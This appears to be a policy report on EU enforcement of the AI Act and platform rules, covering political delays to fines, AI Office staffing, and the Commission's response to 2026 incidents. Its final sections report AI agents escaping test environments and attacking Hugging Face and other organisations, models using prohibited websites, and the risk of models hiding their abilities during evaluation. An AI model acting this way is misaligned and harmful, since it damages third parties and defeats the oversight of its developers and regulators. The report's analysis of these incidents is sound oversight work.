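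Reuters' *Google adtech fine on hold as EU awaits lower US car duties* (2025) cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said the Commission was delaying the fine because it was waiting for the United States to cut its tariffs on European cars. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) reports that senior figures outside the competition team worried about the timing and severity of the decision.

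The Commission denied that Šefčovič had intervened to cancel the fine. It replied that the investigation was "still ongoing" and that it had taken no decision, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*. That reply does not contradict the reports, since a fine that a commissioner blocks before adoption is not yet a decision.

On 5 September, four days after the planned date, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion (Macfarlanes, *Google adtech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement*). None of these accounts claims that the amount changed. The delay might have lasted longer if journalists had not reported it, but there is no way to check.

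Šefčovič broke no rule by objecting, since the commissioners adopt such fines together, and a defender of the present system would call his objection an exercise of political responsibility. But car tariffs have no bearing on whether Google broke competition law. According to MLex, even Gail Slater, then the US Justice Department's head of antitrust, had reportedly conveyed that the adtech cases should stay separate from the trade talks.

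### Why the Google decision of 2026 took so long

In spring 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt and the news service Capitol Forum reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had personally stopped a DMA fine on Google, according to heise online's *Halt of Google fine?*. The Commission had supposedly finished its investigation and planned to announce the fine in March. More than 30 civil society groups protested in a letter to von der Leyen on 5 May, while acknowledging that the report was unconfirmed (Check My Ads, 2026).

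Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there was "absolutely no political blocking" of cases. He added that the Commission decides when a case is technically ready and cares less about the fine than about serious commitments from the company. The Azerbaijani news agency Report published his remarks in Russian in *ЕК отвергает политический аспект в деле против Google, но решение затягивается* (2026).

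Some evidence supports his account. In November 2024, Google announced more than 20 changes to its search results in Europe, which price-comparison sites considered insufficient. The Commission found Google's later offers inadequate too and gave it more time in early 2026 to improve them, according to IO+'s *Google ordered to pay €890M in EU antitrust ruling* (2026). By July, Google was testing changes that the Commission called "substantial progress". A regulator with no role in trade policy might also have waited for these changes.

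The technical explanation is less convincing for the delay in July. Handelsblatt, citing senior EU officials, reported that von der Leyen was holding back the announcement to avoid provoking Trump during a NATO summit in Ankara (dts Nachrichtenagentur, *EU verschiebt Google-Strafe aus Rücksicht auf Trump*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson replied only that the Commission would not hesitate to take the next steps as soon as possible. The fine came about two weeks after the summit. This timing supports the report but does not prove it, because the approaching summer break also gave the Commission a reason to act then.

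The fine may also have shrunk during the spring. The civil society groups understood that the Commission had planned a fine in the single-digit billions for March, according to Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express ‘Grave Concern’*. By 25 May, Handelsblatt's sources put it in the high hundreds of millions, according to Reuters' *EU plans to fine Google high triple-digit million euro sum, Handelsblatt reports* (2026). The final fine was €890 million. The Commission says it based the amount on the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breaches, and Google's new proposals would not obviously reduce any of these. However, the March figure comes from anonymous sources and could have meant a fine of just over €1 billion.

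The evidence for a political delay therefore varies a lot in quality:

| Claim | Basis | How strong |
|---|---|---|
| The trade commissioner delayed the adtech fine in 2025 | His own public remarks, several news reports and a four-day gap | Strong |
| Von der Leyen postponed the DMA fine from March 2026 | Anonymous sources; the Commission denies it and has a technical explanation | Moderate |
| She postponed the announcement because of the NATO summit | Anonymous senior officials and matching dates | Moderate |
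| The Commission lowered the DMA fine to avoid retaliation | A comparison of two leaked estimates | Weak |

### American threats and European replies

The US government threatens the EU mainly through Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs. Two days before the Google fine, American lawmakers urged Trump to open such an investigation into the DMA and DSA (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, had also warned the EU to stop imposing fees on American technology companies. The Commission announced the fine anyway, a day before new US tariffs were due (Axios, *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine*, 2026).

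In response, Trump wrote on 24 July that the EU would pay "a very big price", and promised to "immediately initiate" a Section 301 investigation and impose a substantial tariff, according to AFP's *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine*. He also said the penalties "will be entirely reversed", although the US government cannot cancel an EU fine. Mason notes in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats and retreated from others.

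Four months later Trump had apparently not carried out this threat. On 28 November a commentator was still urging him to open the investigation formally (Townhall, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans*, 2026). Three days earlier the US had proposed new tariffs on the EU, but the Trade Representative's office based them on excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). They would go up to 15%, or 20% if Washington is dissatisfied with consultations or with how the EU keeps its existing commitments (National Law Review, *Tariff-ied!*). The US could use the higher rate to apply pressure during the first cases against AI developers. A threat can also influence the Commission even if no tariff follows, because the Commission has to decide before it knows whether Trump will carry it out.

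In public, commissioners deny that any of this affects them. "Our duty and obligation is to comply with the laws," Ribera told reporters after the Google fine, according to Nairametrics' *EU fines Google $1 billion under landmark Digital Markets Act* (2026). Virkkunen defended the decision as ensuring a level playing field. Commissioners would say the same under pressure, so their decisions are better evidence than their statements. In November 2025 the US openly demanded concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. Ribera called this blackmail, and the Commission fined X within two weeks.

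The Commission has given way to political pressure more clearly when making laws than when enforcing them. According to Bruegel, it suspended work on an EU-wide digital levy in 2021 after American pressure, and in 2024 it dropped sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services after the US threatened to shut European companies out of American public contracts. Dropping a proposal is easier than dropping a case, since a proposal creates no legal duties and no file that a court or the Ombudsman could examine. Pressure may therefore do more to weaken the next amendment to the AI Act than to stop an investigation under it.

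### Bias against American companies

Trump complains that the EU enforces its rules too harshly, to raise money and protect European competitors. A partisan opinion piece in Townhall quotes Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, calling a Google fine of roughly $5 billion "a new revenue stream" that could reduce member states' payments to the EU budget. The remark suggests that some governments welcome the money. But Haddad has no vote on the Commission's fines, and if the Commission wanted revenue, it would be unlikely to stop at 1% or 1.5% of the maximum fine.

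All four companies in the table are American, which is weak evidence of bias because American companies own most of the platforms the DMA covers. The Commission's early DSA cases also included TikTok and AliExpress, which have Chinese owners. A fair test would compare an American company with a European one that had broken the same rule. AI regulation may eventually allow this comparison, since France's Mistral has the same basic duties as OpenAI and Google.

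Excessive enforcement is also easier to detect than leniency, because a company that thinks its fine is unfair can go to court. The EU's General Court annulled a €1.49 billion fine on Google over its AdSense advertising service, though the Commission has appealed, according to Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*. In the Android case, judges cut Google's fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion, and the Court of Justice upheld the reduced amount on 2 July 2026. These judgments show that the Commission sometimes gets cases wrong or goes too far, but not that it did so because Google is American.

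### Early penalties or "constructive dialogue"

Shortly before the Commission gained its powers over AI models, SaferAI, a French non-profit, and other organisations and researchers published an open letter urging von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use those powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories argued that the credibility of the rules depends on penalties in appropriate cases. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, said she expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years and wanted the message on record before the first decisions. She suggested starting with the few companies that develop the most capable models, and possibly with cyber risks, without neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because nothing visible has gone wrong yet.

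The letter's argument is strongest as a response to political pressure. If the Commission gets companies used to early and regular questions, each new step looks routine. Washington can more easily present a case as an attack if the Commission waits a year and then acts against one American developer.

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission used the same phrase about Google on the day it fined the company, so dialogue does not rule out a penalty. Dialogue can also be useful because companies know more about their models than the Office does, and talks can fix a problem faster than a fine. But outsiders cannot tell a long dialogue from a political postponement, as the Google case shows. The Commission could make the difference clearer by publishing, at the end of each case, the date when its case team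 considered the file ready for a decision.

The DSA is a precedent for combining the two approaches. Its duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within four months, but it imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks these early cases still made platforms take the law more seriously. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information less than a month after it gained its powers, which fits the letter's advice. The proceedings the Commission plans against OpenAI and Anthropic would go further. If they took as long as the case against X, any fine would come in late 2028 or after, close to the end of Trump's term in January 2029.

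### Whether independent regulators did better

One direct comparison supports having an independent regulator. On 3 September 2025, while the Commission was holding back its adtech fine, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced a €325 million fine on Google over cookies and advertising in Gmail. The CNIL had no trade talks to protect and no trade commissioner who could object. But its fine was about a ninth the size of the Commission's and attracted much less attention in Washington, so the CNIL may have faced less pressure.

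Evidence from Britain is mixed. Ofcom opened its investigation of X despite the risk of American retaliation, but opening a case is easier than imposing a large fine. In January 2025 the British government replaced the chair of its competition authority, another independent regulator, with a former head of Amazon's UK business, because it wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. Governments may therefore be able to influence a regulator by choosing who runs it, even when they cannot intervene in its cases.

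The American research that Bruegel cites as evidence of political distortion also suggests that an independent European agency for AI would face political pressure. Lambert's study found that bank regulators, several of them formally independent, acted less often against banks that lobbied them. Mehta and colleagues found that mergers were more likely to get a favourable outcome from the two US competition authorities if the companies came from the districts of powerful members of Congress who oversaw those authorities. One of the two, the Federal Trade Commission, was set up as an independent agency. Both studies show correlations, and banks that lobby may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

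There are too few cases to tell how often trade policy delays the Commission's decisions, or by how much. Google's case might have taken the longest of the three opened on the same day even with a different enforcer. There is also no earlier period to compare, because all the platform decisions in the table were made under the same Commission president and while the same US president was in office.

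The adtech case shows that a trade commissioner can hold up a finished decision. The four-day delay made no practical difference to a fine for past conduct. But the commissioners would probably also decide together whether to take a widely used AI model off the market, and a four-day delay could matter a great deal if that model were helping people attack hospitals. The AI Office's earlier steps, such as requests for information, are less exposed to such delays because a senior official could sign them.

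## Whether the AI Office has the staff, expertise and access it needs

Even an enforcer free of political pressure needs access to advanced models and staff who can test them. Some critics of the AI Office therefore care more about how well the EU staffs it than about where the EU places supervision. Jimmy Farrell, who works on European AI policy at the think tank Pour Demain, believes the Commission needs a different administrative approach as well as more money. In tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on POLITICO's reporting, he calls for competitive pay, secure contracts and direct channels of communication, none of which requires a new institution.

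A shortage of experts can also be a reason to concentrate them in one place. Poland chose to create a single AI regulator partly because its government feared that separate authorities would compete for the same few specialists, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. At EU level, the same reasoning favours whichever body already employs the specialists. A new agency would compete with the AI Office for staff unless it took over the Office's teams.

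Moving the Office from the Commission to a separate agency would not by itself solve its problems with pay. Most EU agencies hire under the same staff regulations as the Commission, so an evaluator would earn about the same at either. The European Central Bank sets its own terms of employment, and lawmakers could give an AI agency similar freedom, but only by writing it into the law.

Close ties to political leaders can even help a small body get money. The US government's centre for testing advanced models, CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department and gets $10 million a year. Its officials now report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear that this will politicise the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more attention and perhaps more funding. In Europe, experts consulted by the AI Office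 said that advanced AI must become a political priority, with "the necessary capacity and structures" to follow through, according to the European Commission.

### How many people supervise AI models

In June 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that more than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models, and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan (2026) gave a lower figure of 36 for the unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and tportal counted 37.

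Complaints about staffing began soon after the Office was set up. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, called it "massively understaffed" in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described slow recruitment in autumn 2025. The Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis*, in Dagens PS, again reported a staff shortage when the Office's enforcement powers began.

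| Date | Whole Office | Staff working on the AI Act or on models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | No figure | 36 or 37 in the safety unit | Stan; tportal |
| August 2026 | About 145 | About 35 on the most powerful models | Dagens PS |
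| September 2026 | No figure | About 40 in the safety unit | The New York Times, via Uuk |

None of these sources explains why the figures for the safety unit differ. Virkkunen may have included recruits who had not yet started, or temporary staff whom others left out. The number may also have changed as people left. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left, according to tportal. A difference of about five people does not change the overall picture.

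The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employed 71 people in July 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Supervising a developer takes lawyers as well as engineers, so counting only the safety unit's 36 staff gives too low a figure. But 71 is probably too high, because the compliance unit also works on the rules for AI systems. The number of people who supervise models is therefore somewhere between 36 and 71.

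These two units account for about half of the Office. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists four others, which cover AI research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. Their staff mainly help Europe develop and use AI, so the Office has much less capacity to enforce the law than its total of about 145 staff suggests.

The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the AI Office's safety and compliance units during 2027. AP reported in July 2026 that the Office was expanding by 38 people, but this may not be a separate increase, because the figure is close to both the number of planned posts and the size of the existing safety unit.

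MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the Office planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run the regulatory sandbox. The Office's wider responsibility for AI systems could occupy many of them, leaving few extra people to supervise models.

### The target of 160

The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the Office have at least 160 people supervising GPAI models by 2030. According to Christoph, Pour Demain found that the Office's projected staff and budget appeared inadequate for the work ahead. He does not explain how the think tank arrived at 160, so the number is more useful as an indication of scale than as a precise requirement.

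In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts also asked for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article. Dagens PS mentions a need for more than 150. These figures may all come from the same estimate, so their similarity is weak evidence of separate calculations. Voss had wanted more people sooner, at least 200 in the compliance and safety units in 2025.

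Reaching 160 people would mean more than doubling the two units' combined staff, or more than quadrupling the safety unit's. If the Commission fills all 40 posts planned for 2027 and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Even if all of them worked only on models, the units would need another 49 by 2030.

AMLA, the anti-money-laundering authority, plans to have about ten people for each financial group it supervises. This is only a rough comparison, because AMLA's staff do not have to test models. At AMLA's ratio, 160 people could supervise 16 developers, 71 could supervise seven, and the safety unit alone could supervise fewer than four. tportal already names five companies under the AI Office's supervision: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

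A small team can check whether many companies have met a simple duty, as the Office did in August 2026 when it checked for missing training-data summaries. Testing models takes far more people. If an evaluation needed three specialists for each of the Code's four main risks, it would occupy twelve people. A unit of 36 could then test three models at once, but it would have no one left to read companies' reports or respond to their lawyers.

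The Office therefore has to choose which risks to neglect. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must not spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. AI Founders expects the Office, with so few staff, to act mostly on complaints. That would leave gaps in supervision, because companies that build on the models may notice a faulty product but are unlikely to discover that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

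### Pay, recruitment and the British comparison

In autumn 2025, the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are good by the standards of most European employers. But leading AI companies can offer technical staff packages worth more than $1 million a year. The Office cannot match them, and the EU's rigid pay scales leave it little room to offer an exceptional candidate more.

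Hiring also takes several months, and Uuk told Transformer that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Recruits normally have to be EU citizens, though the EU's staff rules allow exceptions. Transformer also describes informal pressure to balance the nationalities of the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of the think tank interface thinks the pool of European specialists is very small, and many of them prefer the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

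The Office has also had trouble filling senior posts. From mid-2024 to the end of 2025, the safety unit had no permanent head, and Lucilla Sioli, who runs the Office, led the unit herself. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy and technology funding. According to tportal, he has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. Knowing how the Commission works may help him hire people and get decisions approved, but he will have to rely on others for technical judgement.

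The Office has nonetheless recruited some strong specialists. Jan Brauner came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. At least two people went the other way in 2025 and left the Office for the UK institute, which has more money and more technical staff:

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
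|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140 (June 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or so people in the safety unit, plus some elsewhere | About 90 |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at its start |
| Nationality | EU citizens, with exceptions | Nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs |
| Power to compel developers | Since August 2026 | None |

Transformer takes its funding figures from the Center for Future Generations, another think tank, and they may cover different periods. AP reports that the US centre's $10 million is about an eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million a year.

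This comparison is good evidence that a body's capacity matters more than which institution it belongs to. The UK institute is part of a government ministry, just as the AI Office is part of the Commission, so legal independence does not explain the institute's size. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. It can also pay more than ordinary civil-service posts do.

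But the institute does not enforce a law, so its specialists can spend their time on research and testing. The AI Office also has to handle complaints, help draft guidelines and build cases that will hold up in court. Even with as many technical staff as the institute, it probably could not test as many models.

The Commission's platform teams are a closer comparison, since they also investigate and fine large technology companies. Christoph says the DSA team has a larger staff but gives no numbers. That team also receives supervision fees from the platforms, a source of income the AI Office lacks.

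The two teams could share some work. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, and Lena-Maria Böswald of interface recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments, according to Uuk. The DSA team could then use a developer's documents about its model, and the AI Office could learn from the DSA team's findings about users how the model behaves in practice. This would save effort on ChatGPT, but not on a powerful model that only a few companies can use.

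### What the Office buys in

Outside evaluators such as METR, which the Commission has already hired, can give the Office skills that would take it years to build. But Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and that some of them also work with the developers.

An honest evaluator that works for both developers and the Commission may still miss the same danger twice. Suppose a developer pays a firm to check whether its model can hide its abilities during a test, and the firm finds nothing. If the Commission later hires the same firm to check the model, and the firm uses the same method, the second result adds little, even though it looks like independent confirmation. Because the field is small, the Commission may have to choose between an expert with ties to a developer and one with less experience.

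The Office can reduce this problem if its own staff know enough to design the tests and question the results. Those staff could repeat the most important test themselves or give the same task to a second evaluator. Without them, the Office would have to accept a contractor's conclusions and would struggle to defend them if the developer challenged them in court.

Permanent staff often come from the industry too, as Möller did. But a developer does not pay them while they work on its case, and EU staff rules let the Commission restrict the jobs that former officials take for two years after they leave. The new posts in the safety and compliance units are contract positions, according to Politis. If the contracts are short, the Office could lose people and their knowledge of the model midway through a long case. This may be one reason Farrell wants secure contracts.

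The scientific panel gives the Office a wide range of expertise but few working hours. If each of its 60 part-time experts worked two days a month, the panel would add the equivalent of about six full-time employees. Panel members are most useful for questions that need a rare specialist for a few days, such as whether a test for biological risks measures the right skills. They cannot do the daily work of reading developers' safety reports.

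Working with other public bodies avoids the commercial conflict. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, already supports the AI Office's department. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Office and the UK institute have overlapping mandates, and considers four levels of engagement between them, from close collaboration to complete separation. The Office could save a lot of time by reusing British tests. Getting the results may be harder, because a developer that voluntarily lets the institute test a model may not want the findings to reach a regulator that can fine it.

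### The Mythos episode

In spring 2026 the Commission wanted to examine two models with strong hacking abilities but did not yet have the power to demand access. OpenAI offered it access to one of them, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer but could not yet say whether ENISA, the AI Office, DG CONNECT or another body would use the access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When POLITICO asked how the Commission would keep the access out of the wrong hands, he promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

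Talks about the other model, Anthropic's Mythos, went more slowly. Anthropic had given access only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with the company, but Regnier said it was too early for him to speculate about access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, he avoided the question. If the Commission had not asked, the slow progress is weak evidence that Anthropic was unwilling to provide it.

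The UK institute had already tested Mythos directly. It had no more legal power over Anthropic than the Commission did at the time, so legal power does not explain why it tested the model first. Its larger technical team and longer experience of testing unreleased models probably helped, since a company has more reason to share a dangerous model with people who know how to test it and keep it secure.

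Another possible explanation is that the institute cannot fine anyone, so a developer may speak more freely to its researchers than to a future regulator. OpenAI's offer shows that fear of the regulator doesn't always stop a company, though OpenAI may also have liked the contrast with its rival. If the fear is common, more staff alone would not secure the Office voluntary access, and the EU might do better to let a separate body run the tests. But the Office would then need a right to see the results, which could make developers just as cautious.

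Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos by June, according to Pisonero Hernández. ENISA has the right expertise for a cyber model, but it does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models, so its access would not automatically give the AI Office what it needs for a case. There seems to be no public confirmation that ENISA tested Mythos or that the AI Office obtained access to either model.

### What the August powers changed

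Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access, and developers know this when they negotiate. But its first formal steps were requests for information, which need far fewer technical staff than an evaluation. According to AP, the Commission also reserves the right to interview a developer's employees during an investigation. Interviews could reveal which safety tests worried the company's own researchers, and the Office could then focus its few evaluators on those tests.

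The new powers are less useful if another government restricts access to the models. The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026) reports that before the end of August, the US administration had ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, which alarmed European governments. Dagens PS describes the measure as an export restriction on Mythos, prompted by concern about its cyber capabilities. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot warned of a "kill switch", meaning that whoever controls the leading models could cut Europe off to coerce it.

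If the Commission demanded access to a model restricted by such an order, the developer would have to disobey either the Commission or the US government. If the Commission threatened a fine, the company would argue that it was not at fault because it had no choice. It could also dispute whether the AI Act applied if it had kept the model out of the EU altogether.

The AI Office would face this obstacle even with more and better-paid staff, and the UK institute could too, since it is also foreign to the United States. The Commission might be able to appoint an American evaluator to run the tests in the United States, if the order allowed the results to leave the country. The Commission would then depend on an outside firm for the work and on the US government for permission to read the report.

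## The 2026 incidents and whether the law reaches models still being tested

In summer 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. These incidents led to the AI Office's first serious enforcement case. The Commission has questioned both companies and may open formal proceedings. But the AI Act exempts testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers the incidents.

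### What happened at OpenAI and Anthropic

In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, from the Portuguese news site ECO, reports that hundreds of agents took part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the computer systems of three organisations without permission during cybersecurity tests.

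In October, Virkkunen also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site. The agents had attacked companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States.

### From the first briefings to possible proceedings

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 31 July | OpenAI and Anthropic brief the Commission |
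| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| 17 September | The AI Board meets, with a briefing on AI incidents on its draft agenda |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 6 November | The Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents |
| 18 November | The AI Board reviews AI incidents |
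| Late November | The Commission has both companies' replies |
| Early December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings |

Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public learned of them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). One official expected the companies to send more information and left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally". The Commission could not yet compel an answer because its powers did not begin until 2 August.

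Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says the Office sent its first requests on Monday 24 August, while Mondaq gives the date as Saturday 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama quotes.

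The number of recipients is also unclear. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, while a smaller group of leading developers received questions about safety. But Boursorama gives more than 30 as the total for both subjects. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies received questions about safety and about 20 about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to about 30, so the figure of more than 30 probably covers both subjects. She also confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

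The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. In October she added that the Office had asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The August requests therefore touched on the summer's incidents but mainly concerned each developer's general practices.

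The Commission also sent the companies guidance on carrying out outside evaluations, according to TVN24. Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, but that expectation comes from the Code of Practice, not Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code.

The Commission's tone sharpened in September, when a spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German article. By then the Commission had also heard of OpenAI models using websites and communication channels that the company's internal rules prohibited. It was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on providers' reports, and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this.

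### The special panel meeting and the follow-up questions

Virkkunen called the scientific panel's special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed loss of control, monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems).

The experts warned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate cybersecurity and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. They also noted that more capable models tend to drift further from what their designers intended. Euronews reported these warnings in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

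After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to a second round of requests, sent only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked for all instances in which models had breached containment. It asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices as a result. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

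The date of this second round is disputed too. Bloomberg places the questions about the incidents in October. But Virkkunen, in Lisbon for the Web Summit, told journalists that the Office had sent them "last Friday", which was 6 November. Her account is more precise, and she gave it within days of the event. It also fits with KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, which counts two requests to each company. Separate requests in August, October and November would have made three.

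Euronews reported in mid-October that the Office had already sent requests about the two companies' incidents, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Euronews may have been describing the August requests. Virkkunen distinguished the broad questions in those requests from the later ones about specific incidents, so the Office probably did not formally ask about the attacks until November.

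KultureGeek, a French technology site, dates the companies' replies to 24 November but gives no source for the date. The Commission has confirmed only that it received replies and is assessing them. According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December, although the decision could slip to January. It had announced none by early December. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

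### What Article 2(8) exempts

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. Putting into service applies to AI systems, and means supplying a system for first use, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose.

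Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The definitions support his reading, since a company whose agent escapes has not supplied anything to a customer, and breaking into another company's computers is presumably not the agent's intended purpose.

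The exemption also has practical reasons behind it. Developers test models for dangerous behaviour by trying to provoke it. If every bad result could lead to an investigation, they might run fewer tests or record less of what they find. A regulator would also struggle to supervise thousands of experiments, most of which never lead to a product.

A Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews reported that the attack affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

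This comparison explains why the public should worry about an escape, but it does not show that the AI Act applies, because a laboratory that lets a virus escape has not put it on the market. Nothing in Article 2(8) ends the exemption when a test causes damage in the EU. The official's rule would also make a company's duties depend partly on luck. If two developers contained their agents equally badly, and one agent attacked a company in Lyon and the other a company in Toronto, only the first developer would face enforcement.

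Article 2(8) contains one exception, for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world test once the agent starts interacting with live systems. But an accidental attack poorly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check compliance.

Other laws still apply to escaped agents despite the exemption. Article 2(8) itself requires testing to comply with other applicable EU law, and victims can sue under ordinary liability rules. In California, a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

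### A stronger case for the Commission

Bloomberg's sources describe a different legal theory, which may be stronger than the one the official gave Euronews. They say the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission would then not have to show that the escape itself put a model on the market. It could examine whether a company already subject to Article 55 had met its duty to assess the risks of its work.

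The wording of Article 55 helps the Commission here. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. According to the Act's recitals, systemic risks can arise over the entire life of a model. Lawmakers would have had no reason to mention development if providers had to consider only the risks from selling a model.

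The duty to notify the Commission about a model above the compute threshold can also begin before release, which shows that lawmakers expected some supervision of unfinished models. Farrell of Pour Demain made a similar argument about Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, he thinks the Act covers cyber risks from pre-training onwards, and gives the Office a basis for some oversight if the developer plans to release the model in the EU.

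A company could reply that Article 2(8) is the more specific rule. Article 55 places duties on the "provider" of a model, and a company becomes one by placing the model on the market. Even on this reading, the duty to consider risks from development could still have a purpose, because companies keep developing their models after launch. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the models that escaped were already on the EU market.

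### Models already on the market

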